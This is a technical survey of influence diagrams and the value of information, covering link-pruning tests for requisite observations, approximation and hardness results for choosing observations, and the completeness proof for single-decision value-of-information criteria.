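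But she has no reason to follow the gossip. To test X for D₂, take D₁ and D₂ as known:

1. D₂ blocks X → D₂ → U.
2. On X → D₂ ← D₁ → U, D₂ is a collider and lets the path through, but D₁ blocks it.
3. D₁ also blocks both paths that go through Y, which are X ← Y → D₁ → U and X ← Y → D₁ → D₂ → U.

X is therefore non-requisite for D₂, and the analyst can remove the link X → D₂. After that, the only route from Y to U goes through D₁, so Y is non-requisite for D₁ and the link Y → D₁ can also be removed. If each variable has two values, removing both links reduces the number of deterministic policies from 4 × 16 = 64 to 2 × 4 = 8.

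The remaining link, D₁ → D₂, is requisite because D₁ affects the profit directly, but it has no value because the managers could agree on autumn beforehand.

### Why the reduction is safe

Nilsson and Lauritzen's procedure goes through the decisions from last to first and removes the non-requisite links to each one. What is left is the minimal reduction. They show that the minimal reduction of a soluble graph is also soluble, and that any optimal policy for it is optimal for the original graph. The second claim follows from the soundness argument for a single decision:

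1. Take an optimal policy for the graph that still has the link X → D, where X is non-requisite for D.
2. Keep the rules of all the other decisions fixed. These decisions now behave like chance nodes, so D is the only decision.
3. By the argument for one decision, some rule for D that ignores X does at least as well as the current one. Put it in place.
4. The new policy doesn't use the link, and it is still optimal. So removing the link leaves the best expected utility unchanged.

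The analyst can repeat this for each removal. In the managers' graph, removing both links leaves the best expected profit at 3, so removing Y → D₁ alone can't lower it. This means the gossip is also worthless to the first manager in the original graph, although the test didn't show this at first.

This argument doesn't use solubility, so the test is also sound for the breeder without records. Solubility matters for finding the best policy, and for van Merwijk and colleagues' 2022 proof that the reduction is complete for links from chance nodes.

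The analyst reaches the same minimal reduction whatever order she removes links in. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove this by showing that removing one non-requisite link never makes another non-requisite link requisite. The order does affect how many passes she needs. If she had visited the first manager before the second, she would have had to return to him. If she starts with the last decision and works backward, she needs only one pass, which takes time proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

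### Nielsen and Jensen's criterion

A year before Nilsson and Lauritzen's paper, two other researchers at Aalborg University claimed a complete test for several decisions. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, first published in 1999, Nielsen and Jensen (2013) studied diagrams that leave the order of some decisions open. They wanted to know when the order makes no difference to the best policy, so they needed to know which observations each decision depends on. They call X required for D if the optimal rule for D depends on X in some compatible model.

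They also wanted to correct the version of Bayes-ball for sequences of decisions, which can follow information about a utility that affects how well the decision-maker can expect to do but not what she should choose. So Nielsen and Jensen first work out which utilities are relevant to a decision D. A utility is relevant if either of these holds:

- a directed path without information links leads to it from D;
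- it is relevant to a later decision that requires D, or that requires an observation D can affect.

An observation X is then required for D if either of these holds:

- X is d-connected to a utility relevant to D, given everything observed before D;
- a later decision shares a relevant utility with D, and it requires either X itself or an observation to which X is d-connected, given everything observed before D.

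The definitions refer to each other, but only ever to later decisions, so an algorithm that applies them reaches the last decision and stops.

The indirect conditions cover cases where one decision prepares for another. In one example, a test can reveal the state of the world to the last decision-maker only if the choices at D₁ and D₂ match. D₂ also has a small payoff of its own, which can change the best choice at D₁, although D₁ affects that payoff only through D₂.

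Lauritzen and Nilsson report that for diagrams with no-forgetting, their reduction removes exactly the links that these rules classify as not required. Repeating one simple test therefore identifies the same links as applying all four conditions.

Nielsen and Jensen state their result as "if and only if" and call their algorithm complete. They sketch a proof that an observation is required only if their rules identify it as required. They say the converse "is apparent from the examples above". Everitt and colleagues later found two faults, which van Merwijk and colleagues also describe.

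One fault is in the conditioning set. Read literally, the rule tests whether X is connected to the utility given everything observed before D, which includes X itself and leaves out D. The standard test conditions on D and the other observations. The formula that Nielsen and Jensen give alongside the rule does include D, so this fault looks easy to repair.

The more serious fault is in Nielsen and Jensen's proof, which assumes that if X is d-connected to a relevant utility, X must matter to the choice in some model. But d-connection guarantees only that the utility depends on X in some model, and the best choice there may still be the same whatever X is, as it was for the traveller in the sunny place. Nielsen and Jensen give payoffs under which X changes the choice in a few small graphs, but they don't show that such payoffs exist in general. Since their rules agree with the reduction, the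 2022 proof implies that their criterion is correct for chance observations under no-forgetting.

### What pruning saves

Programs that solve influence diagrams usually divide the variables into overlapping groups and store a table for each group, with one entry for every combination of values. The size of the largest table largely determines how much computation is needed. Nilsson and Lauritzen give an example with four decisions in which the reduction removes three links. The largest table then covers four variables instead of the six needed by the standard method, so if every variable has two values, it has 16 entries instead of 64. Removing links accounts for only part of this saving. Their method can also process the variables in any convenient order, while the standard method must work backwards in time.

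Their method often passes more messages between the tables, but some are unnecessary. If a message concerns only variables that the decision-maker already observes, it can't change her choice, so the program can skip it. In a second example, this cuts the number of messages from 20 to 10.

Madsen and Nilsson (2013), in the 2001 paper *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, compare three ways of doing the calculations on an already reduced diagram. They count 776 arithmetic operations for Nilsson and Lauritzen's original scheme and 590 for a scheme named after the HUGIN software. The third, lazy propagation, postpones multiplications until they are needed. The paper reports 280 operations for it, although the separate counts in its table add up to 366. All the counts come from a single small diagram, and they don't measure running time.

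Pruning doesn't help the breeder with full records. The pig's health is hidden, and every earlier test and injection gives some information about it, so every link is requisite. Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, describe a robot with the same difficulty. The robot moves through a maze and can detect only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. At each step it has 16 possible readings and five possible moves, including staying put. At the second step, it may have to remember any of up to 16 × 5 × 16 = 1,280 combinations of readings and moves, and at the tenth, any of up to about 2 × 10¹⁸. If it remembers its moves but forgets its earlier readings, the number at the second step falls to 80.

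Unlike pruning, forgetting a requisite observation can make the best policy worse, by about 2 kroner in the pig example. It can also make the graph insoluble. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) shows that finding the best policy for limited-memory diagrams is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

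## Computing and approximating the value of observations, 1993 to today

If a graph does not show that an observation is worthless, the observation's value has to be calculated from the probabilities and payoffs. For one survey with two possible results, the calculation takes a few lines. A company that can choose among 20 such surveys has about a million sets of surveys to compare, and the full set alone has about a million combinations of results, each with its own best decision.

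### One observation at a time

The usual shortcut is the myopic procedure. The decision-maker values each observation as if she will see only that one before acting, then subtracts its cost. She buys the one with the highest net value, updates her probabilities on the result and repeats the process. She stops when no single observation is worth its cost. With 20 surveys, each round takes at most 20 calculations.

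Each of these calculations can still be slow if it means solving a large influence diagram from scratch. Programs that solve diagrams arrange their groups of variables in a tree and work from the outermost groups towards a root. In 1997, Søren Dittmer and Finn Jensen proposed using the same tree to calculate the value of each earlier observation. To calculate the value of seeing X before D, they added X to the groups closer to the root, which multiplies the size of each of those groups' tables by the number of values X can take.

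Shachter showed two years later how to get the same numbers without the larger tables. After solving the diagram once, the program sets X to its first possible value and recalculates only the groups between X and the root, reusing the old results for the others. It repeats this for each value of X and adds up the results as soon as it has found the best choices at D. The tree also shows that seeing X before D has no value if X is not in any group with D and is either closer to the root than D or on a separate branch. In one of Shachter's examples with three decisions, this rule is enough to determine the value of seeing X before the third decision without any arithmetic.

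The method evaluates a change in one variable at a time, which can be misleading. In the bet on whether two coins match, seeing only one coin is worth nothing. If each look costs 0.1, the myopic procedure therefore stops without looking at either coin and misses the net gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from seeing both.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out that the myopic procedure is inconsistent, because it values each observation as if it were the last and then allows more. Their paper, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, was a 1991 conference paper whose journal version appeared in 1993. They knew of little research on how much the inconsistency matters. Anthony Gorry had found in 1968 that the myopic assumption did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Jayant Kalagnanam and Max Henrion had proved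 in 1990 that the myopic procedure is optimal if utility is linear and the hypotheses determine the evidence exactly, which excludes most medical tests.

### Adding up weights of evidence

Heckerman and colleagues were working on Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Their method assumes two hypotheses, two options, and pieces of evidence that are independent of each other given the hypothesis. It starts like the myopic procedure but doesn't stop as early:

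1. Calculate the net value of each observation on its own. If any is positive, make the best observation.
2. Otherwise, list the observations from the highest net value to the lowest.
3. Calculate the net value of the first two together, the first three, and so on.
4. If any of these is positive, make the first observation on the list, update, and start again. If none is, act.

With *n* observations, step 3 has at most *n* sets to check instead of 2ⁿ. But a set of *m* yes/no observations still has 2ᵐ combinations of results. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them by giving each result a weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Because the evidence is independent given the hypothesis, the weights can be added, and the decision-maker should act when the total exceeds a threshold.

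In the launch problem, the company risks 60 to gain 100, so it should launch if the probability of a good market is above 60/160 = 0.375. The initial probability is 0.5, so the threshold for the total weight is ln(0.375/0.625) = −0.51. A survey that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 if it is favourable and −0.41 if it isn't. One unfavourable result doesn't stop the launch, so one survey is worth nothing. Two unfavourable results have a total weight of −0.82, which is below the threshold and stops the launch, so two surveys are worth 2.8.

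The sum of many independent weights is roughly normally distributed, by the central limit theorem, so its mean and variance are enough to estimate the probability that it exceeds the threshold. Suppose the company runs 25 of the 60% surveys. In a good market, the total weight has a mean of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 1.99, and it exceeds −0.51 with probability 0.90. In a bad market, the mean is −2.03 and the probability is 0.22. By this estimate, the surveys are worth about 18.3. The exact value is 18.1, which is easy to calculate from the binomial distribution because the surveys are all alike. If they all had different accuracies, an exact calculation could require going through 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations of results.

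If each survey costs 0.5, the myopic procedure buys none. The new method calculates that the first two together have a net value of 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, so it buys one. But it only checks sets from the top of the list, so it can miss a good pair whose members are far apart on the list. The independence assumption also rules out the two-coin example, since anyone who knows that the coins match can infer one from the other. Heckerman and colleagues handle some dependent evidence by merging each dependent group into a single variable.

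### Exact answers on chains, and hardness beyond them

Exact solutions are possible if the variables form a chain, in which each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin 2014, first published in 2009) gives the example of temperature in a building over a day. A controller chooses a heating setting every hour, and the payoff for that hour depends on the setting and the true temperature. A battery-powered sensor can take only a few readings, and the problem is to choose when to take them.

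If the sensor reads the temperature at 9:00 and 13:00 but not in between, no other reading adds anything to what these two reveal about 11:00. Each reading therefore cuts the chain into two parts that can be solved separately. Let *L*ₐ:ᵦ(*k*) be the best total payoff for the hours strictly between *a* and *b* if the controller knows the readings at both ends and can have *k* more, and let *R*ⱼ be the payoff at hour *j* when the reading at *j* is known. If all readings cost the same,

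$$L_{a:b}(k)=\max\Big\{L_{a:b}(0),\;\max_{a<j<b}\big[R_j+L_{a:j}(0)+L_{j:b}(k-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here *j* is the first new reading after *a*, and the remaining *k* − 1 readings come after *j*. An algorithm can fill in a table of these values, starting with *k* = 0. Krause and Guestrin prove that it finds the best set of readings within a budget of *B* after (*n*³/6 + O(*n*²))*B* evaluations of expected payoffs, where *n* is the length of the chain. Choosing 10 readings from 100 takes about 1.7 million evaluations, compared with about 17 trillion possible sets. The formula above uses later readings as well as earlier ones. For a controller that has to act immediately, the same algorithm works with only the reading at *a*.

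Other problems that are easy on chains, such as updating probabilities on evidence, are also easy on polytrees, which are graphs without loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. Krause and Guestrin found that this is not true of the value of information. Their results involve #P-complete problems, which are as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and NP^PP-complete problems, which researchers believe are harder still. An NP^PP-complete problem involves searching for a good choice and doing that kind of counting for each candidate.

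- Computing the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete even for a Naive Bayes model, in which one hidden state affects several observations that are otherwise independent, like the market and its surveys. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can even approximate this value to within any fixed factor.
- On polytrees, deciding whether some set of observations within a budget reaches a given net value is NP^PP-complete.
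- The same decision is NP^PP-complete for two chains that depend on each other, such as the readings of two sensors in neighbouring rooms.

The first proof turns a logical formula into a Naive Bayes model in which the value of seeing everything equals the number of solutions. Computing that value would therefore count the solutions, and approximating it to within any factor would show whether there are any. Krause and Guestrin also note that random sampling can estimate the value to within a small absolute error. The two results are consistent because the proof needs payoffs that grow exponentially with the number of observations, and an error that is small compared with the largest payoff can still be large compared with the value itself.

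On temperature data from a research laboratory, the exact algorithm chose up to 24 hourly readings. When limited to fewer than about half of them, it reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than spacing the readings evenly or choosing them one at a time. With more readings, choosing one at a time almost matched the best fixed set. For several sensors, Krause and Guestrin improved each sensor's schedule in turn while holding the others fixed, much as single policy updating does for decision rules, and with the same risk of stopping at a local optimum. In a building where three sensors controlled the lights, one reading per sensor per day gave almost the same results as ten. They estimated that taking fewer readings could triple battery life without much loss.

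### Diminishing returns and greedy selection

Choosing one observation at a time comes with a guarantee if the observations have diminishing returns. Let *V*(*A*) be the value of a set of observations *A*. It is submodular if adding X to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one:

$$V(A\cup\{X\})-V(A)\;\ge\;V(A'\cup\{X\})-V(A')\quad\text{whenever } A\subseteq A' \text{ and } X\notin A'.$$

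The greedy algorithm starts with no observations and repeatedly adds the one that raises *V* the most. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if *V* is submodular, never decreases as observations are added, and is zero for the empty set, then the greedy set of *L* observations has at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best set of *L*.

To see why, let *A*\* be the best set and *Aᵢ* the greedy set after *i* steps. Adding all of *A*\* to *Aᵢ* can't make it worth less than *A*\*. By diminishing returns, the gain from adding all of *A*\* is at most the sum of the gains from adding its members to *Aᵢ* one at a time. There are *L* of them, and none gains more than the greedy choice, so

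$$V(A^*)\;\le\;V(A_i\cup A^*)\;\le\;V(A_i)+L\,\big[V(A_{i+1})-V(A_i)\big].$$

Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/*L* of the remaining gap to *V*(*A*\*). After *L* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*L*)ᴸ of *V*(*A*\*), which is less than 1/e of *V*(*A*\*). Greedy selection thus achieves at least 75% of *V*(*A*\*) with two observations and about 70% with three, and this guarantee falls towards 63% as *L* grows.

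Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, first published in 2005, apply this to the expected reduction in entropy. It is not submodular in general. If S is whether two fair coins match, the first coin removes no uncertainty about S and the second removes all of it. But it is submodular if the observations are independent of each other given S. In that case the reduction is

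$$I(S;A)=H(A)-\sum_{X\in A}H(X\mid S),$$

where *H* is entropy. The sum grows by the same amount whenever X joins the set, however large the set is. The first term has diminishing returns because X is never more uncertain, on average, after someone has seen more. The coins fail the condition because each reveals the other once S is known.

They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant factor than 1 − 1/e for this problem unless P = NP, even if the entropies are easy to compute. When they aren't, sampling can estimate them, and by their bound about 1,060 samples are enough to estimate the remaining entropy of a yes/no variable to within 0.05 bits with 99% confidence. If observations have different costs, an algorithm that tries every starting set of three and then adds observations by gain per unit of cost has the same guarantee, but its running time grows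 with the fifth power of the number of observations.

Before this, many programs chose the observation whose result was most uncertain. In a sensor network, this rule favours sensors at the edges of the building, because they are far apart and their readings are poor predictors of each other. But part of what an edge sensor measures is outside the area of interest. In Krause and Guestrin's tests on laboratory temperatures, five sensors chosen to reduce uncertainty about the rooms predicted the temperatures better than 20 sensors chosen for their own uncertainty.

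The guarantee doesn't extend to decisions. The launch surveys are independent given the market, so their entropy reduction has diminishing returns: the first 60% survey removes 0.0290 bits of uncertainty and the second 0.0279. But the first survey adds nothing to the value of the decision, and the second adds 2.8. Krause and Guestrin use a similar example to prove that decision value is not submodular even in Naive Bayes models. A hidden label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Someone can guess it, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 3 if she is wrong, or decline. Each of two signals is right three times in four. Guessing after one signal has an expected gain of 0, so one signal alone is worthless. The two signals agree with probability 5/8, and guessing the label they agree on then earns 0.6 on average, so the pair is worth 0.375.

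Without submodularity, the greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the company can afford two observations, and the options are two 60% surveys and a check that detects a bad market 1% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The check alone is worth 0.3 and each survey alone is worth nothing, so the greedy algorithm takes the check first. Adding one survey to the check gains nothing, because an unfavourable result still leaves the probability of a good market at 0.40, which doesn't change the decision. The greedy pair is therefore worth 0.3, while the two surveys together are worth 2.8. With a weaker check, the greedy pair would be worth even less.

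### Deciding what to observe next

The decision-maker can often do better by waiting for each result before choosing the next observation than by choosing the whole set in advance. If the company's first 60% survey is favourable, a second one can't change its decision. If the first is unfavourable, the second is worth 5.6. A company that runs the second only after an unfavourable first gets the pair's full value of 2.8 but pays for 1.5 surveys on average instead of 2.

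Krause and Guestrin can also find the best plan of this kind on chains in polynomial time. For example, a plan might be to measure the temperature in the morning, and again in the evening if it was high or at noon if it was low. With *d* possible values per variable, the algorithm needs *d*³*B*²(*n*³/6 + O(*n*²)) evaluations, even though the number of possible sequences of results grows exponentially. On polytrees, finding the best plan is NP^PP-hard.

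Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended the greedy guarantee to such plans in 2011, under a condition they called adaptive submodularity. It requires that the expected gain from an observation, given the results so far, never rise as more results come in. If this gain is also never negative, the plan that always picks the observation with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best plan with the same number of observations. Both conditions hold, for example, when an installer wants sensors to cover as much floor area as possible, each sensor works or fails independently, and the installer learns whether each one works after installing it.

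This condition is stricter than ordinary submodularity because it must hold for every result, not just on average. Entropy reduction can violate it even when the surveys are independent. If the probability of a good market is 0.9, an 80% survey removes 0.10 bits of uncertainty on average. After one unfavourable result, the probability falls to 0.69 and the next 80% survey removes 0.24 bits on average. The launch decision also violates the condition, because the second 60% survey is worth nothing at first but 5.6 after an unfavourable result.

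### When the decision-maker forgets

Computing the value of an observation in a limited-memory diagram means finding the best policy twice, once with the observation and once without it. Finding it even once is hard, since Mauá and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy has an expected utility above a given threshold is NP-complete, even if the graph is a polytree and no variable has more than three values.

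They illustrate such graphs with a game in which players in separate rooms take turns to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing its contents or what the others did. The urn holds at most two balls, removing from an empty urn puts two in, and everyone wins if it ends up empty. This version is easy to plan when there are at least four players, since the last four should add, add, remove and remove, in that order. But with other probabilities, the same graph can encode the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete.

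If variables can have any number of values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, even on polytrees. If the number of values and the treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, are bounded, an algorithm by Mauá and colleagues finds a policy as close to the best as the user wants, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy. Their exact algorithm builds policies piece by piece and discards a partial policy if another is at least as good however the rest is filled in. It solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies.

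Khaled and colleagues' program searches through possible choices and skips most of them. For a robot in a maze, it first solves an easier problem in which the robot always knows where it is. By Good's theorem, the solution gives an upper bound on what the robot in the original problem can achieve from any point. The program skips a move if its bound is no higher than what another move is already known to achieve. It also merges histories that the robot can't tell apart, so the search is smaller when the robot forgets.

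Khaled and colleagues' program took 50 minutes to solve a ten-step maze problem with about 10¹⁵⁶ policies, and each extra step made the search nearly four times as long. In a game where two agents must avoid opening a door with a tiger behind it, the program solved eight steps in 53 minutes. The longest exact solution they cite from earlier work had four steps. Solving time did not depend only on size, since one random problem with 19 decisions took 46 seconds, while one with 13 took over 16 minutes. Their largest random problem had 10¹⁵² policies, far more than Mauá and colleagues' 10⁶⁴, but the two groups used different problems, and Khaled and colleagues say a definite comparison would need a direct test.

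### Simulation and regression in health economics

Health economists use the value of information to decide whether a trial is worth running before a health service adopts a treatment. Their models calculate the costs and health benefits of each treatment from many uncertain quantities, such as death rates and side effects. There is usually no formula for the expected payoff after a given trial result, so analysts simulate it. The direct method is nested simulation:

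1. Draw one set of values for the uncertain quantities, and simulate a trial result from them.
2. Update the probabilities on that result, draw many new sets of values, run the model on each, and average the payoff of each treatment. Record the highest average.
3. Repeat both steps many times, average the recorded numbers, and subtract the best expected payoff without a trial.

With 1,000 simulated trials and 1,000 draws for each, the model has to run a million times. Using fewer draws in step 2 overstates the trial's value, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. In the launch problem, one 60% survey is worth zero, but a single draw per simulated result gives an estimate of 30, the value of perfect information, because the procedure always picks the best choice for the market it drew. With ten draws, the estimate is still 4.5 on average.

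Mark Strong, Jeremy Oakley and Alan Brennan published a shortcut in 2014 for computing the value of learning some of a model's quantities exactly, and extended it to trial data a year later with Penny Breeze. The extended method uses regression to estimate each treatment's expected payoff given a trial result. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 sets of values, and for each one runs the model once and simulates one trial result. For each treatment, she fits a curve that predicts its payoff from the trial result. She then takes the highest prediction for each simulated trial, averages these, and subtracts the best average payoff without a trial. This takes 1,000 runs of the model instead of a million. Analysts often have these runs already, because they use them to report how uncertain the model's conclusions are.

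For the 60% survey, the fitted curve is the average payoff of launching after each of the two results. With 1,000 draws, each average uses about 500, and the estimated value of the survey averages about 0.1. Nested simulation with the same 1,000 runs, split into 100 results with ten draws each, would give 4.5.

Before fitting the regression, the analyst has to reduce a real trial's data on hundreds of patients to a few numbers, such as the average difference between the groups. This summary is a garbling of the full data, so by Blackwell's theorem it can't be worth more than the data, and a poor summary will make the trial look less valuable than it is. A curve flexible enough to follow the noise will make the trial look more valuable than it is.

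## Proving the test complete for one decision, 2019 to 2021

An analyst needs to calculate an observation's value only if the graph's arrows don't already show that it is zero. The test for requisite observations is sound, but it might miss some observations that are worthless in every model compatible with the graph. If it does, a sharper test could find them, and analysts are estimating probabilities they don't need.

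With two decisions, an observation can be requisite but worthless in every model with the same graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues point out that this is true of the second manager's view of the first one's choice, because the first manager can always settle on one best option.

Completeness is plausible for a single decision because the decision-maker observes only chance variables, whose values nobody can fix in advance. Proving it requires constructing, for every graph and every requisite observation X, a compatible model in which X has value. Nielsen and Jensen's attempt showed only that U depends on X in the model, which isn't enough. The other observations might also provide all the information that X would give her.

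### The theorem

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, supplied such models for all graphs with one decision. Let O be the observations of D and U_D the utilities downstream of D, and let X be any variable that isn't downstream of D. Their theorem is that

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) > 0 \text{ in some compatible model} \iff X \not\perp U_D \mid \{D\} \cup (O \setminus \{X\}).$$

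The right-hand side is the condition for a requisite observation. The left-to-right direction is the soundness result from the 1990s, and the right-to-left direction is completeness. So for one decision, no test that uses only the arrows can correctly rule out more observations than this one.

X can be a variable that the decision-maker doesn't already see. Earlier researchers wanted to know which links an analyst could delete, but Everitt and colleagues also wanted to know what a decision-maker would like to find out. They defined an agent as having an observation incentive for X if its best expected utility is higher with a link from X to D than without one. In a given model, this is the same as X having a positive value of information. An agent with this incentive may base its best choice on X if it already sees X, and otherwise may try to infer X from other evidence or find a way to observe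 it. Their examples are a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis.

The theorem requires at least one utility that D can affect and that is d-connected to X. Suppose the only arrows are D → U₁, X → U₂ and the information link X → D. X is worthless here because it gives no information about U₁ once D is fixed, and no choice can change U₂.

### A path for information and a path for control

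If X is requisite, the graph contains two paths to the same utility U:

- The info path runs from X to U and is active given D and the other observations. Its arrows can point either way.
- The control path is a directed path from D to U.

The names "info path" and "control path" come from van Merwijk and colleagues in 2022. In the 2019 paper, they were the backdoor and frontdoor supporting paths. In the proof, a random bit travels along the info path and the decision-maker's choice along the control path, and U is higher if the two match. She can be sure of matching the bit only if she sees X.

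The simplest info paths have no colliders. Such a path either leads from X to U along the arrows, or starts at a common cause V and leads from there to both X and U. The model is as follows:

1. V, or X itself if there is no common cause, is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1.
2. Every other node on the info path before U copies the node before it, so the bit reaches both X and U.
3. D is a choice of 0 or 1, and the nodes on the control path copy it.
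4. U is 1 if the two bits that reach it are equal and 0 otherwise.
5. Every other node is always 0, including any other utilities.

A decision-maker who sees X chooses D = X and gets 1, while one who doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average whatever she does, because none of her other observations varies. Seeing X is therefore worth 0.5. This is a coin-guessing game in which the result of the flip and the guess are passed along longer paths.

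The last step matters if other observations could reveal the bit. Suppose a company sees two surveys of the same market, with arrows S → X₁, S → X₂, S → U and D → U, and links from both surveys to D. Both surveys are requisite. If both were perfectly accurate, neither would add value once the other was observed. In the model for X₁, the first survey is perfect and the second always gives the same result, so X₁ is worth 0.5. This model is compatible with the graph because an arrow allows a node to depend on its parent but doesn't require it. Swapping the two surveys shows that X₂ can also have value.

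### Colliders and exclusive-or

Making the other observations constant doesn't work if the info path contains a collider, because such a path is active only if the decision-maker observes the collider or something downstream of it. That observation has to carry part of the message but must not reveal all of it.

The smallest example has the info path X → W ← Q → U and the edge D → U, and the decision-maker sees X and W. This is the graph of the swapped survey codes, where Q is the market, W is the survey result and X is the news about whether the clerk swapped the codes. X can help her only to interpret W.

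In the model, X and Q are independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1. W is their exclusive-or, written X ⊕ Q, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. U is 1 if D equals Q and 0 otherwise.

| X | Q | W = X ⊕ Q | X ⊕ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the column for Q, so someone who sees both X and W can choose D = X ⊕ W, which always equals Q and earns 1. If she sees only W and it is 0, the first and last rows are possible, and Q is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If W is 1, the two middle rows are possible, and again Q could be either. So with W alone she earns 0.5 whatever rule she follows, and X is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

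In the survey example, the clerk swaps the codes half the time, so the result is useless on its own, but a board that knows whether he swapped them can work out the state of the market. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same operation, with W as the coded message and X as the key.

Simpler choices for W would fail. If W copied Q, she could match Q without seeing X, and X would be worthless. If W copied X, nothing she saw would depend on Q. She can learn nothing about Q from the exclusive-or alone, but she can work out Q exactly once she also sees X.

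### Longer paths

An info path with more colliders has the form

$$Q_0 \to W_1 \leftarrow Q_1 \to W_2 \leftarrow Q_2 \to \cdots \to W_n \leftarrow Q_n \to U,$$

where each arrow can stand for a longer chain of nodes that copy the bit. Q₀ is X itself if the path leaves X along an outgoing arrow. Otherwise it is the first fork on the path, and X receives a copy of its bit. Q₀ to Qₙ are independent coin tosses, each collider is the exclusive-or of the bits on either side of it, and U is 1 if D equals Qₙ. The decision-maker should choose the exclusive-or of everything she sees on the path:

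$$X \oplus W_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus W_n = Q_0 \oplus (Q_0 \oplus Q_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus (Q_{n-1} \oplus Q_n) = Q_n.$$

Every bit except Qₙ appears twice, and the two copies cancel because the exclusive-or of a bit with itself is 0. With two colliders, suppose the decision-maker sees X = 1, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0. Because W₁ = 1, Q₁ differs from X, so Q₁ = 0. Because W₂ = 0, Q₂ equals Q₁, so Q₂ = 0 too. The exclusive-or of the three observed bits, 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0, is also 0.

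Without X, she knows only where the sequence of bits changes. If every bit from Q₀ to Qₙ were reversed, all the colliders would keep their values, but Qₙ would be the opposite. In the example with two colliders, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0 fit both 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1. Since all sequences are equally likely, Qₙ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever she sees, and she earns 0.5. X is therefore worth 0.5 however long the path is.

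The general proof also has to deal with paths that overlap or don't reach D directly:

- The decision-maker may see only something downstream of a collider, such as a report on W₁. The nodes between them then copy the collider's bit until it reaches something she sees.
- The info path may meet the control path before U. For example, the market and the launch decision may both affect sales, and only sales affect the profit. The comparison then takes place at the meeting point. Sales are 1 if the launch decision matches the market and 0 otherwise, and the profit copies sales.
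- Two colliders may reach her through the same observation. Suppose W₁ and W₂ both affect a report R, and she sees only X and R. In the 2019 proof, R has two separate entries, one for each bit, so she sees both.

### What changed in 2021

When Everitt and colleagues published the theorem again in 2021, they renamed "observation incentive" to "value of information". They defined an observation as material if removing it lowers the best expected utility, and a variable as having value of information if it would be material after adding a link from it to D. Together, these two steps are equivalent to the 2019 definition, so the theorem has the same content.

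In the 2019 model, each node had a probability distribution given its parents, as in an ordinary influence diagram. In the 2021 model, each node was an exact function of its parents and its own random input, which was independent of the others. This makes it possible to ask what the agent would have chosen in a particular case if X had been different. The value of information doesn't depend on the answers to such questions, but the new proof uses them.

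The 2019 proof uses the values 1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, and products in place of exclusive-or. The product of two of these values is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, and U is the product of D and the last bit. The best rule with X earns 1, and every rule without X earns 0 on average, so X is worth 1 instead of 0.5. The size of this difference doesn't matter, because the theorem only requires it to be above zero, and multiplying the payoffs by 100 would also multiply the difference by 100.

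The 2021 proof begins with a result about response incentives. A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, there is some case in which setting X to another value would change the agent's choice. X may be far upstream of D. The proof starts from a directed path in the minimal reduction, from X through a requisite observation to D, and builds a model like the one from 2019, except that variables can also be 0. X is normally 1, and the observation is the product of X and the first random bit. Setting X to 0 makes the observation 0 whatever the bit was, so the agent can no longer work out the last bit. Any policy that earns 1 must therefore make a different choice in some cases when X is 0. If X is itself the observation, it carries the random bit, as before.

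Completeness for the value of information then takes three steps:

1. Add the link X → D if it isn't there. If X passes the test, the link is requisite and is part of the minimal reduction.
2. The link is a directed path from X to D, so there is a model in which every optimal policy responds to X.
3. Without the link, the agent can't work out the last bit in that model, so its best expected utility is lower.

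The 2021 proof also handles colliders that share an observation differently, by choosing a new info path through the shared observation. In the example with the report R, the new path is X → W₁ → R ← W₂ ← Q₂ → U. W₁ now copies X, W₂ copies Q₂, and R is their product. Each such change leaves the path with fewer colliders, so the process ends, and no observation has to carry more than one bit.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues credited Nielsen and Jensen with a completeness proof for a related notion, but were unsure whether that notion matched their own. By 2021 they had found faults in that proof and described their own as the first correct one.

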